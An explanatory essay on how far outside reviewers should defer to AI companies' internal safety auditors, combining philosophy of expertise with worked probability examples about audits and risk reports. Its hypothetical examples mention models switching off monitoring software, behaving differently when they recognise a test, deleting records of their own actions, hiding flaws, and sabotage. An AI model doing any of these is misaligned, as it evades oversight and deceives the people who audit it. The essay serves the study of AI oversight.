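# How to judge whether AI safety researchers and auditors deserve deference

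## The judgements AI companies rely on, and the problem of checking them

Companies that build the most capable AI models decide whether to train, use and release them partly on the word of their own staff. Some employees test the models for dangerous abilities or signs of deception. Others check the safeguards, write the company's argument about how much danger remains, or forecast where the technology is heading. People outside the company see only part of the evidence, so they often have to decide how far to defer to these employees. Deferring means moving one's belief or decision towards another person's judgement because it is theirs, further than their stated reasons alone would justify. An outside reviewer who assesses the staff's judgements needs grounds for deference, and a senior title or a confident manner may be poor ones.

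### Who judges, and what depends on it

Internal auditors are employees who assess their own company's models, safeguards or risk claims. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one such group, the Alignment Stress-Testing team. This team and METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, both reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its summer 2025 models might act against their developers' intentions. The internal team had access to evidence beyond the published text. It endorsed the company's estimate that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible", though it doubted some of the argument behind it.

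Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, experts and reviewers advise on the risks, but two officers decide how to respond. In the version that took effect on 8 July, the company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a risk report, which is a written argument, with evidence, about how much danger the models pose. Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, comment on weak methods and gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do about development and release. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who help to choose the board, learn of the decision afterwards. They must give their own approval only where the company relies heavily on a marginal risk argument,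 which is an argument that its models look less dangerous once one allows for the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

Internal judgement also determines when outside review begins. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. The company decides whether a model is highly capable, and the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust judges whether the omitted information is that important. The policy has also let the trust request a review since April 2026.

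OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes a looser arrangement in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. At every stage, staff judge whether the protections, such as monitoring and sealed computing environments, are together sufficient for the model's abilities. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review those judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but this wording leaves open how often either does so.

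In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document that contains its danger thresholds. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An outsider may therefore struggle to establish whose expertise is behind a rating.

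A single rating can change the safeguards a model requires. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This meant that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI based this belief on further evidence and evaluations gathered since an earlier, more tentative assessment, and the new rating meant that stronger safeguards were required.

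Strategists are employees whose forecasts and views on AI development shape the company's safety policy. Their influence is harder to trace because their judgements are premises of the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), holds that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, rather than being fixed. A related forecast underlies Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but gives the forecast as its reason for no longer committing to meet its strictest recommendations if other developers do not.

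### Four parts of one judgement

The judgement that a model is safe enough to release combines an observation, an inference, a forecast and a decision about acceptable risk, and evidence that establishes one of these may do little to support the next. Suppose auditors give a model 500 chances to switch off the software that monitors it, and observe that it never does so. They infer that the model has no tendency to escape oversight, and forecast that it will cause no serious harm of this kind in its first year of public use. The company then decides that the remaining risk is worth taking.

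If a model makes no attempts in 500 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/500, or 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Over a million similar opportunities in ordinary use, that rate would mean 6,000 attempts. This bound holds only if the trials resemble ordinary use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness of being tested is more common than the company believes.

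The same report concludes that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) is "very unlikely" in the models under review. It bases this on four narrower claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training processes actually used, and an assessment of the models' behaviour. Two of the four claims use the rating "unlikely", and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are reasonably independent, but they provide much less support if they share a blind spot, such as a kind of hidden aim that none of the company's methods can detect. Someone who has spent years building and breaking such tests is better able than most people to judge whether the evidence is independent or shares a blind spot.

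Even a rule that looks like a matter of measurement can depend on forecasts. One way for a model to count as "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automated research as a plausible cause. Forecasts of harm also depend on what attackers, users and rival companies will do. Technical knowledge helps with these forecasts, but someone who is excellent at testing a model may still be mediocre at predicting what happens after its release.

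An expert can estimate how large a chance of harm remains, what the harm would involve and what would be lost by delaying. Those estimates do not determine what risk is acceptable, which also depends on how large a chance of harm a company may impose on people who never agreed to it, and on how to weigh benefits for some against dangers to others. Anthropic separates these questions in its requirements for risk reports, which call for the evidence and an analysis of each threat, followed by a "risk-benefit determination" in which the company explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

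GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of Anthropic's policy defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Since the version of February 2026, Anthropic can also consider what other developers are doing when it decides whether to pause. A model could therefore fail the old standard and pass the new one with the same test results.

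The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives a parallel from the COVID-19 pandemic: a good judge of claims about viral evolution is usually not qualified to say whether lockdowns do more good than harm. The virologist lacks some of the relevant facts, and economists could supply some of these. The decision also requires weighing one group's losses against another's. An outbreak can show that a forecast was wrong, but no later event will show that this weighing was correct. Long practice in thinking about risk may well make a safety researcher a better adviser on such questions, because it teaches people to notice consequences that others overlook, but it does not give the researcher the standing to settle them for everyone else.

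### Expertise and the signs of it

Whether a safety researcher has an advantage in observing, inferring and forecasting depends on what expertise is. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines it in terms of truth. An expert in a domain has a substantial number of true beliefs about it, more than the vast majority of people have, and can use them to reach true answers to new questions. Goldman requires the number to be substantial so that someone who is only slightly less wrong than others, in a field where nearly everyone is badly wrong, does not count as an expert. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not the belief is correct.

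That threshold matters in AI safety because even the best auditor at finding hidden aims in models might miss most of them. A company that hired the best auditor available would not learn from this whether the auditor was good enough.

Goldman also separates a field's primary questions, which its researchers want to answer, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Someone who has mastered only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. For an auditor, "Would this model sabotage its developers' work?" is a primary question, and "Which experiments bear on it, and what are the objections to them?" is a secondary one. An hour's conversation can show that an auditor knows the literature, but not whether their view of the gravest risks is true, because the events in question have not happened. On narrower matters, such as whether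 a filter stops a known way of tricking the model, auditors can soon find out whether they were right, and so can demonstrate expertise in the strong sense.

Goldman's own concern is whether a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other can have good reason to believe one over the other without becoming an expert. He calls this the novice/two-expert problem. The philosopher John Hardwig had held that laypeople must rely on experts blindly because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman answers that a layperson can lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. He lists five possible sources of evidence that a layperson can use to judge this.

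- The arguments that the experts give. Most of their premises lie beyond the layperson's reach, but the layperson may notice that one expert keeps meeting the other's objections while the other has no reply. Goldman warns that polish in debate can imitate this.
- The agreement of other experts, which adds weight only so far as those others did not simply follow the first.
- Appraisals by people in a position to judge experts, including the degrees and accreditations that institutions confer.
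- Interests and biases that could distort an expert's view, whether or not the expert is sincere.
- The expert's track record. Goldman thinks this may be the best source of all, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may become one that anybody can check later.

### Where the outside reviewer stands

Few people who review AI companies are laypeople in Goldman's sense, meaning people with no opinions on the subject worth relying on. A reviewer may have trained models, run evaluations or tested software for security flaws professionally. Goldman treats how experts appraise one another as a second problem, and takes his account of it from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. A scientist compares a colleague's claims with their own beliefs on the subject, then uses the colleagues who pass this comparison to appraise others. An outside reviewer can do some of this. For example, a computer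 security specialist can check an auditor's statements about security directly, but may have to judge the same auditor's statements about biological weapons on other grounds.

Above all, reviewers lack information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public material rarely shows the exact conditions under which a company ran an evaluation, whether the results generalise, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad ones. They propose four levels of assurance for audits, the top two of which they judged not yet feasible in January 2026. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out serious deception by the company. Inside access does not remove the difficulty. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one group of embedded evaluators, outside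 reviewers who work inside OpenAI with some of the access its staff have, may not publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI attests to it or the evaluators can establish it independently.

Another of Goldman's examples better fits an auditor who lacks information rather than skill. A juror who did not see a crime can still ask whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Similarly, a reviewer can ask which versions of a model the internal auditor examined, for how long and with what tools, and whether the auditor saw the training records or only a summary. If the answers reveal gaps, the auditor's conclusion deserves less weight, however skilled the auditor is. The company can often fill these gaps by opening its files, but it cannot supply a missing skill as quickly.

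The reviewer also tends to hear only one side. Goldman's layperson watches two rivals answer each other, but a company usually issues a single official view. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, the public receives the risk report, while the internal feedback on it goes to the board and the trust. The reviewer therefore cannot see who answers whose objections. Agreement among colleagues is also weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people, because colleagues share an employer, a body of evidence and often their training. The reviewer has to decide how far to rely on the company's view at all, rather than only which of two rivals is more credible.

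### The sceptical challenge

Levy doubts that Goldman's five sources can do what Goldman wants. He accepts that they are real marks of reliability and that people already use them, but he argues that using them well takes the expertise that laypeople lack. To tell whether an expert won an argument on substance or by fluency, one must understand the substance. To tell whether a consensus is independent, one must know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another, and the right amount varies even between neighbouring specialities. To use appraisals by higher authorities, one must know which authorities to trust. In long-running disputes, both sides can usually point to impressive credentials, and each accuses the other of bias.

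Track records are similarly hard to judge when people disagree about what counts as success. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's brake pads. If the new pads work, the customer has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads but very little evidence that the old ones needed replacing. In the same way, if an AI company goes a year without a catastrophe, its safety team's safeguards may have helped prevent one, or the model may never have been capable of the harm.

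Levy compares a layperson who applies the five sources to an "epistemic trespasser", philosophers' term for an expert who passes judgement in a field outside their competence. Trespassers are unreliable, so learning that a belief came from trespassing is a reason to doubt it, and Levy thinks the same holds when laypeople adjudicate between experts. On his account, the five sources only extend the trust a person already has. People who trust a company will trust the auditors it vouches for and people who distrust it won't, but neither group has found independent support for its view. He recommends improving the environment in which people form their trust, so that the visible signs of reliability more closely match actual reliability.

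The argument works only if the person judging has negligible expertise, which is false of many outside reviewers. It also requires that assessing an expert take roughly as much expertise as answering the expert's question. Levy qualifies this second premise in a footnote, granting that adjudicating between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, partly because the adjudicator can build on whatever the experts agree about. Spotting a gap in an audit also takes some competence, but much less than filling it. A reviewer who could not have designed an audit of a frontier model may still see that the 500 trials were all short tasks when customers will run the model for days, or that the auditors never tested the version the company intends to release.

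Levy also argues that people will already have used any track record that is easy to read, so the disputes that persist are the ones it cannot settle. That is plausible for climate science, after decades of public argument, but much less so for a field as young as AI safety, where a reviewer may find that nobody has yet collected an auditor's past predictions or tested the auditor on a model with a known flaw.

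Partial expertise can make it harder to notice the limits of one's knowledge, though. A layperson generally knows that the subject is unfamiliar, but a machine-learning researcher reading a risk report may move from the chapters on model behaviour to those on biological weapons without noticing the change of field. Levy points out that knowing where one field ends, and which skills carry over into the next, takes knowledge of both. Reviewers also come largely from the same small community as the people they review, and Goldman notes that two specialists in one field commonly owe their views to the same third party. A reviewer may therefore find an auditor's reasoning convincing because both learned it from the same people. Even a skilled reviewer cannot assess an experiment that the company has not disclosed.

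## What deference means and how much weight a judgement earns

Deference comes in degrees. The furthest a reviewer can go is full deference, which philosophers define exactly. Let H be a claim such as "this model has a serious hidden flaw". A reviewer fully defers to an auditor about H if, for every number x that the auditor might report,

P(H | the auditor's probability for H is x) = x

Here P stands for the reviewer's probabilities, and the upright bar means "given that". The reviewer adopts whatever probability the auditor gives, so if the auditor puts the chance of a flaw at 40%, the reviewer does too. *Containing Multitudes* (Evnine 2019) gives a version for plain beliefs, in which treating someone as an expert means believing a claim on condition that the expert believes it, and disbelieving it on condition that the expert disbelieves it. This attitude can lapse. Someone who learned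 that a rival had hypnotised the expert into a belief would stop treating her as an expert, at least on that occasion.

Partial deference covers everything between full deference and ignoring the auditor. A reviewer who starts with an estimate of 10%, hears the auditor say 3% and moves to 6% has partly deferred.

### Better information and better judgement

Full deference combines trust in two things, which Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, separates. One is the adviser's information, and the other is the adviser's judgement, meaning the way they form opinions from that information. A weather forecaster may have excellent data and be too drunk to interpret it. She may also be sober and skilled but lack a relevant fact, for example that her listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. If she puts the chance of rain at 5%, the listener should not adopt that figure, but should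 not ignore her either. The right figure is the one she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga writes this as

P(H | the adviser has probabilities P′) = P′(H | X)

where X is whatever the listener knows and the adviser does not.

If an auditor's only advantage is information, the company can remove the need for deference by giving others the same files. An advantage in judgement would remain, because others would interpret those files less well.

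A reviewer can also use the formula to account for evidence that the insider lacks. Suppose an auditor puts the chance of a serious flaw at 3%, and several customers then tell the reviewer that the model deleted records of its own actions. Ideally, the reviewer would show the auditor these reports and ask for a new figure. If that is impossible, the reviewer can estimate what the figure would be. Suppose such reports are ten times as likely for a flawed model as for a sound one. The odds of a flaw then rise from 3:97 to 30:97, which is a chance of about 24%. The reviewer's figure is now eight times the auditor's, even though the reviewer has deferred to the auditor's judgement throughout. This calculation would count the same evidence twice if the auditor had already seen the reports, so the reviewer needs to know what the auditor examined.

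Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable, even after this correction. If a forecaster announced that it would rain aubergines, her listener would conclude she had lost her mind. The listener should also have some doubt about whether the forecaster was a good choice of adviser. Similarly, if an auditor puts the chance of a flaw at one in a billion, a reviewer should doubt the auditor, because no method for examining AI models justifies that much confidence.

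Full deference is also difficult when experts are unsure of their own standing. Suppose a reviewer resolves to adopt the opinions of the company's best-informed auditor, whoever that is. That auditor may not be certain that she is the best informed. Once the reviewer supposes that she is, the reviewer is certain of something she doubts, so their opinions cannot match on every question. Some philosophers revise the definition so that the reviewer adopts the opinions she would hold if she learned that she was the expert. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that this revision is too permissive. In its example there are two possibilities, and whichever is true, the expert gives it a probability of only 20%. If she learned that her opinions were the expert's, she could work out which possibility was true. The revised rule therefore counts a person as deferring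 to her even though that person knows her actual opinions favour the false possibility.

They propose that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision by using that person's opinions instead of one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting the person's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. The preference can be limited to a subject. Someone may want a forecaster's opinions for decisions that depend on tomorrow's weather, but not for deciding whether to throw out last week's bananas. By this definition, a reviewer who would let an auditor choose which tests to repeat, but would hesitate to use the auditor's probability of a flaw to decide whether the model goes on sale, does not fully defer to the auditor about the flaw.

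### Replacing one's own reasons

According to the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's Preemption Thesis, a person who has found a real authority should adopt the authority's belief and, in the words of *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), "replace all of her previous reasons" bearing on the question with the fact that the authority holds that belief. This goes further than giving the authority a lot of weight.

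Lackey (2017), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out Zagzebski's argument for deferring to an authority before attacking it. The first premise is that people must trust their own faculties, because any attempt to prove those faculties reliable would have to use them. The second is that someone who uses those faculties as well as they can may conclude that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out. (Zagzebski also offers a version in which the resulting belief is more likely to survive the person's own careful reflection.) The third is that anyone who has reached this conclusion would only do worse by mixing their own reasons back in. The authority's belief should therefore replace those reasons. The person still remembers them but does not weigh them, just as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires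 it still knows about being late and the price of a ticket but does not weigh either.

The argument depends mostly on its last premise, and the defence of that premise comes from the political philosopher Joseph Raz. He imagines someone who is wrong more often than the authority on some questions, and who makes up their own mind before giving the authority's answer some extra weight. When the extra weight changes their mind, they err at the authority's rate, but when they still disagree, they err at their own higher rate. Raz concludes that they can match the authority only by following it every time. Zagzebski adds experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the next colour. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. Humans tend to choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25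 × 0.25).

### The expert as adviser

Lackey objects that the view leaves people defenceless against a bad authority. If a churchgoer regards a pastor as an authority on morals, and the pastor says women are morally inferior to men, then on this view it is rational for the churchgoer to believe the pastor, whatever evidence they have to the contrary. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can show that someone is no authority. If a doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour, the patient would trust the doctor less than their own belief that this is too many. But Lackey points out that the dose looks absurd only because of what the patient already knows about pills. To notice that it is absurd, the patient has to weigh the doctor's word against that knowledge, which the view rules out.

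The same difficulty arises when two authorities disagree, because the person deferring has set aside the evidence that might show which is right. And if an authority turns out to be worthless, someone who relied on it has little evidence of their own to fall back on. A regulator would be in this position if it stopped running its own tests because it trusted a company's auditors, then found out that they were unreliable.

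Lackey proposes that we always treat experts as advisers and weigh their word with our other evidence. Her model is the expert witness. A court does not tell jurors to adopt an expert's conclusion, and it often lets them hear another expert for the other side. An adviser should also be able to explain and defend the advice. In one of her examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a competent colleague told her so in a brief conversation. The diagnosis is true, and she may even know that it is, but Lackey thinks she should not assert it as an expert because she cannot answer his questions about it. The head of an audit team who has read only the last page of a colleague's report would be in a similar position when presenting its conclusions to a regulator.

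Lackey also argues that people can identify good advisers even when they can't tell who is right, because they can see who explains things clearly, listens and takes objections seriously. These criteria suit a hospital ethics consultant, whose job is largely to help a family think. They are less useful for finding out whether a model has a hidden flaw, because an auditor can meet them all and still miss most flaws. Lackey also requires experts to be reliable, but her other criteria do little to measure reliability.

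### What the authority has already taken into account

In *Epistemic Authority*, the philosophers Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited form of replacement on different grounds. They appeal to the idea of an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop relying on a piece of evidence, rather than a reason to think the conclusion false. If a wall looks red to someone who then learns that a red lamp is shining on it, its appearance no longer supports the belief that it is red, though it may still be red. Constantin and Grundmann think an authority's belief typically has this effect on a layperson's own reasoning. It gives the layperson reason to think that someone has already evaluated the same evidence better, so the layperson should stop relying directly on that evidence.

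This version avoids some of Lackey's objections because it gives a reason for setting one's own view aside, and that reason can fail. If the auditor never saw the customers' reports, the auditor's conclusion cannot be a better evaluation of them, and the reviewer may keep using them. If the auditor did study them, the reviewer's own impression is only a second and probably worse reading. Constantin and Grundmann's argument and Elga's formula both imply that one should defer to the expert on the evidence the expert has handled and add any evidence the expert lacked.

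Outrageous claims are a problem for the view that an expert's judgement should replace a layperson's own. *Preemptive Authority* argues that some of them are true, so a layperson cannot reject an expert's judgement merely because it sounds outrageous, though a supporter of replacement can still find grounds for rejecting some such claims. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends Constantin and Grundmann's argument and allows rational disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* objects that some accounts that allow such disagreement cannot explain how a layperson and an authority could rationally keep disagreeing. Grundmann's book *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026) tries to respect the authority of experts without placing it beyond laypeople's scrutiny.

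How much a reviewer should defer to an auditor depends largely on whether the auditor is an authority on the question at hand. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) distinguishes this from being an expert. A person has authority on a particular question only if their belief about it is well founded. A superb auditor who had two days with a model before its release is still an expert, but may have no authority on whether the model would sabotage a month-long project.

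### Overriding a yes-or-no verdict

Suppose an auditor and a reviewer answer the same yes-or-no question about each of 100 models. The auditor is right about 90 and the reviewer about 70. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree about 34 models, of which the auditor is right about 27 and the reviewer about 7. If the reviewer always followed their own opinion instead of the auditor's, they would lose 27 correct answers and gain 7. Raz is therefore right that someone less reliable than the expert should not override the expert merely because they disagree.

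Now suppose the reviewer overrides the auditor in only 10 of the 34 cases. Each override corrects a mistake if the auditor was wrong and creates one if the auditor was right. If the auditor was wrong in 7 of the 10, the final score rises from 90 to 94. If the auditor was wrong in 3, it falls to 86. Overriding raises the score only if the expert is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. The expert's overall record matters only because it affects that proportion, so occasionally overriding even an excellent expert can raise the score if the reviewer chooses the cases well.

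Lackey makes a related point against Raz. She suggests three policies, which are to follow an authority except when one knows it is wrong, except when one is certain it is wrong, or except when one finds its claim highly doubtful. She expects each to do better than always following the authority. Only the first is guaranteed to, because one can know that the authority is wrong only if it is. People are often certain of things that are false, and a newcomer may find highly doubtful what is commonplace to a specialist, so the other two policies have to pass the same test as any other override.

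A reviewer therefore needs some way to find out who was right in past disagreements. Elga argues that it would be absurd to conclude that one judges better than an adviser simply by noting the disagreements and assuming that the adviser made most of the mistakes. A reviewer with good reason to override the auditors has usually found something specific, such as an arithmetical error or evidence that they tested the wrong version of the model.

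In the same example, a reviewer who discards their own opinion loses information about how likely the auditor is to be right. When the two disagree, the auditor is right in 27 cases out of 34, or 79%. When they agree, the auditor is right in 63 cases out of 66, or about 95%. So the reviewer should accept the auditor's answer either way, but be less sure of it when they disagree. The replacement view and the adviser view therefore lead to the same verdict but can lead to different levels of confidence. The reviewer's opinion would add less if they had merely repeated part of the auditor's reasoning less well, because their mistakes would then be related to the auditor's.

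Confidence matters because the two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. Suppose that releasing a seriously flawed model would do 19 times as much harm as holding back a sound one. Releasing a model then makes sense only if the chance of a serious flaw is below 5%. A reviewer could accept that an auditor's "clean" verdict is 91% likely to be correct and still advise against release.

Outside reviewers have another reason to weigh an expert's judgement rather than replace their own with it, because they usually have to justify their conclusions to other people. In *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, Ward (2016) distinguishes a strong and a weak conception of epistemic authority and argues that only the weak one suits courts or any other setting where reliance on experts can be publicly justified.

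### What a clean verdict is worth

The weight an auditor's verdict deserves depends on how often the auditor passes flawed models and how often the auditor flags sound ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw. If the auditor catches 60% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, 40 flawed models and 855 sound ones pass. Of the 895 models that pass, 40 are flawed, so a clean verdict lowers a model's chance of having a serious flaw from 10% to about 4.5%.

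| Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean verdict | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |

A clean verdict from the weakest of these auditors hardly changes the estimated chance of a flaw, because that auditor passes most flawed models as well as nearly all sound ones. A warning from the same auditor triples that estimate. A reviewer can therefore reasonably take an internal auditor's warning seriously while giving little weight to the same person's reassurance.

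A false-alarm rate this low has little effect on how much a clean verdict should reassure us. If the auditor with the 60% detection rate never raised a false alarm, a clean verdict would bring the chance of a flaw to 4.3% instead of 4.5%. The share of models that have a serious flaw before the audit matters much more. If that share were 30%, the same clean verdict would leave the chance at 15%. Two reviewers who agree about the auditor's accuracy may therefore disagree about the model because they assume different shares.

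Outsiders seldom know an auditor's detection rate, and estimating it requires testing the auditor on models with known flaws. After a clean verdict, the chance of a flaw is 8.6% if the auditor's detection rate is 20%, and 0.6% if it is 95%. If a reviewer thinks the two rates are equally likely, the chance is 4.7%. This is slightly higher than the average of 8.6% and 0.6% because weak auditors give more clean verdicts, so a clean verdict is slight evidence that the auditor is weak.

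A 4.7% chance of a flaw looks like what a pass from a moderately good auditor would leave, but there is still large uncertainty about which kind of auditor passed the model, and someone could resolve it. If the limit for release is 5%, the reviewer would approve the model. If the reviewer first checked the auditor, there is a 52% chance they would find it was the weak kind, which would raise the chance of a flaw to 8.6% and put the model over the limit. A reassuring verdict is worth little until someone establishes the auditor's detection rate, and doing so may change the decision more than another audit by the same person would.

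A single detection rate can also mislead, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the 100 flawed models have obvious flaws and half have flaws that someone, or the model itself, has hidden. The auditor catches 95% of the obvious flaws and 20% of the hidden ones. The overall detection rate is 57.5%, and a clean verdict again leaves a 4.7% chance of a flaw. But of the 42.5 flawed models that pass on average, 40 have hidden flaws. If hidden flaws do more damage, the audit has reduced the danger by less than the fall to 4.7% suggests.

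### When auditors agree

A second opinion can partly make up for the weakness of the first. After an auditor with a 60% detection rate passes a model, the chance of a flaw is 4.5%. If another auditor with the same error rates examines the model independently and also passes it, the chance falls to 1.9%. If the second auditor just copies the first, the chance stays at 4.5%.

Goldman generalises this into an argument against counting heads. His example is a guru (in the ordinary sense of the word, though Elga uses it for an adviser whose judgement one trusts completely) with followers who believe whatever the guru believes. Some formal models of consensus would give each follower's opinion additional weight. Goldman shows why this is wrong. The support that a second person, Y, adds once a first person, X, has endorsed a claim H depends on the ratio

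P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Suppose an independent auditor with a 60% detection rate judges that a model is sound. The auditor passes 95% of sound models and 40% of flawed ones, so the ratio is about 2.4, and a pass multiplies the odds that the model is sound by that amount. A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement leaves the odds unchanged. Goldman notes that the ratio is also 1 for a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, if that rate is the same for true and false claims. He calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

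A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may reach the belief independently of the first, as when two laboratories run separate experiments. Or they may listen to the first person's reasons, look for objections the first had not considered, and agree only after answering them. An auditor who reads a colleague's report before beginning can therefore still give a useful second opinion, provided the auditor would have objected if the report had been wrong.

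The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, one should assume that experts' opinions do not depend on each other in this way, and so may count how many experts hold each view. Goldman thinks this is unsafe because specialists often share influences. When experts disagree, he would look at how reliable and independent the members of each side are, and he accepts that a smaller group may outweigh a larger one.

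Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects what he calls Goldman's non-independence principle, the claim that an opinion should carry no extra weight if it depends entirely on another already counted. He argues that the principle is not true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples are unconvincing. He still finds some truth behind it in economists' work on information cascades, in which people copy those who chose earlier and can all end up making the same mistake. He ends with a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold.

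Goldman's algebra is correct when the ratio is 1, but it is harder to say how often that holds for real followers, because people frequently choose whom to follow. The auditor in the earlier example was equally likely to have a detection rate of 20% or 95%, and his clean verdict left a 4.7% chance of a flaw. Suppose a knowledgeable colleague endorses the verdict without looking at the model, because she has seen the auditor work and trusts him. If she would endorse a strong auditor 90% of the time and a weak one only 30% of the time, her endorsement lowers the chance of a flaw to 2.7%. It does so because it is evidence about the auditor's ability, even though she knows only what he told her about the model. An endorsement from a colleague who would have trusted any auditor the company appointed would leave the chance at 4.7%. When several people endorse an audit, a reviewer should therefore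 find out whether they examined the model, examined the auditor or did neither.

Independence does not guarantee reliability. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, examines Finnur Dellsén's attempt to prove that agreement among more autonomous experts is better evidence. The proof compares two groups whose members are each equally likely to accept a claim, and assumes that both groups are equally likely to agree on it when it is true. The more dependent group agrees more often overall, so under this assumption its extra agreement must all occur when the claim is false. Wright points out that one could as easily assume that the groups are equally likely to agree on a false claim, which would reverse the conclusion. Dependence alone does not determine which assumption is right. Two experts who explain their reasoning to each other become more likely to agree, but this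 may be because together they have ruled out alternatives that neither could rule out alone.

Wright values autonomy because it lets a group raise more kinds of criticism of a claim, and this works only if its members differ. Ten identical experts, each deciding alone, would in effect check the same evidence ten times.

A clean verdict from the auditor who catches 95% of obvious flaws and 20% of concealed ones left a 4.7% chance of a flaw. A second clean verdict, from an auditor who has never met the first but uses the same methods and has the same detection rates, lowers the chance only to 3.8%, because the second auditor tends to miss the same flaws. If the second auditor instead catches 20% of obvious flaws and 95% of concealed ones, the chance falls to 0.5%. Both of these second auditors would catch 57.5% of the original 100 flaws, so a company that compared only their overall detection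 rates would have no reason to choose the more useful one.

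## Credentials and experience

Few auditors have a measured detection rate, so people who choose auditors or decide how far to trust them usually have to go by degrees, publications, certificates and years in the field.

### What a credential certifies

A credential certifies that established members of a field judged someone to have mastered its methods. Examiners award a doctorate when a thesis meets the standards of their subject, and managers at an AI company promote researchers whose work they think is good. Both groups compare the person's work with what they regard as good work, and neither has to check how often the person's judgements turned out to be true. A credential is therefore evidence of accurate judgement only to the extent that the work a field regards as good is also accurate.

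Grundmann gives the example of Franz Gall, a phrenologist who judged people's characters from the shapes of their skulls. Gall was never an expert, because nobody can competently assess a personality from a skull, whereas Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his time, even though he knew less about astronomy than schoolchildren do now. A college of phrenologists could have set difficult examinations and failed most of the candidates, and those who passed would still have been no better at judging character. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also warn against using a type of reasoning as the standard for expertise, since an astrologer's reasoning can be elaborate, consistent and wrong.

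A reviewer can ask how the people who awarded a credential would have noticed if their methods did not work. A flying school would notice quickly because its graduates would keep crashing, but a department that taught people to foresee disasters that have never happened might not notice for decades. AI safety includes both work whose failures show quickly and work whose failures may go unnoticed for decades, and the same person often does both.

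### When experience produces skill

Experience can also mislead, because someone can repeat the same mistake for 30 years. The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their minds and made good decisions. Another psychologist, Daniel Kahneman, had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong. The two expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that they mostly agreed.

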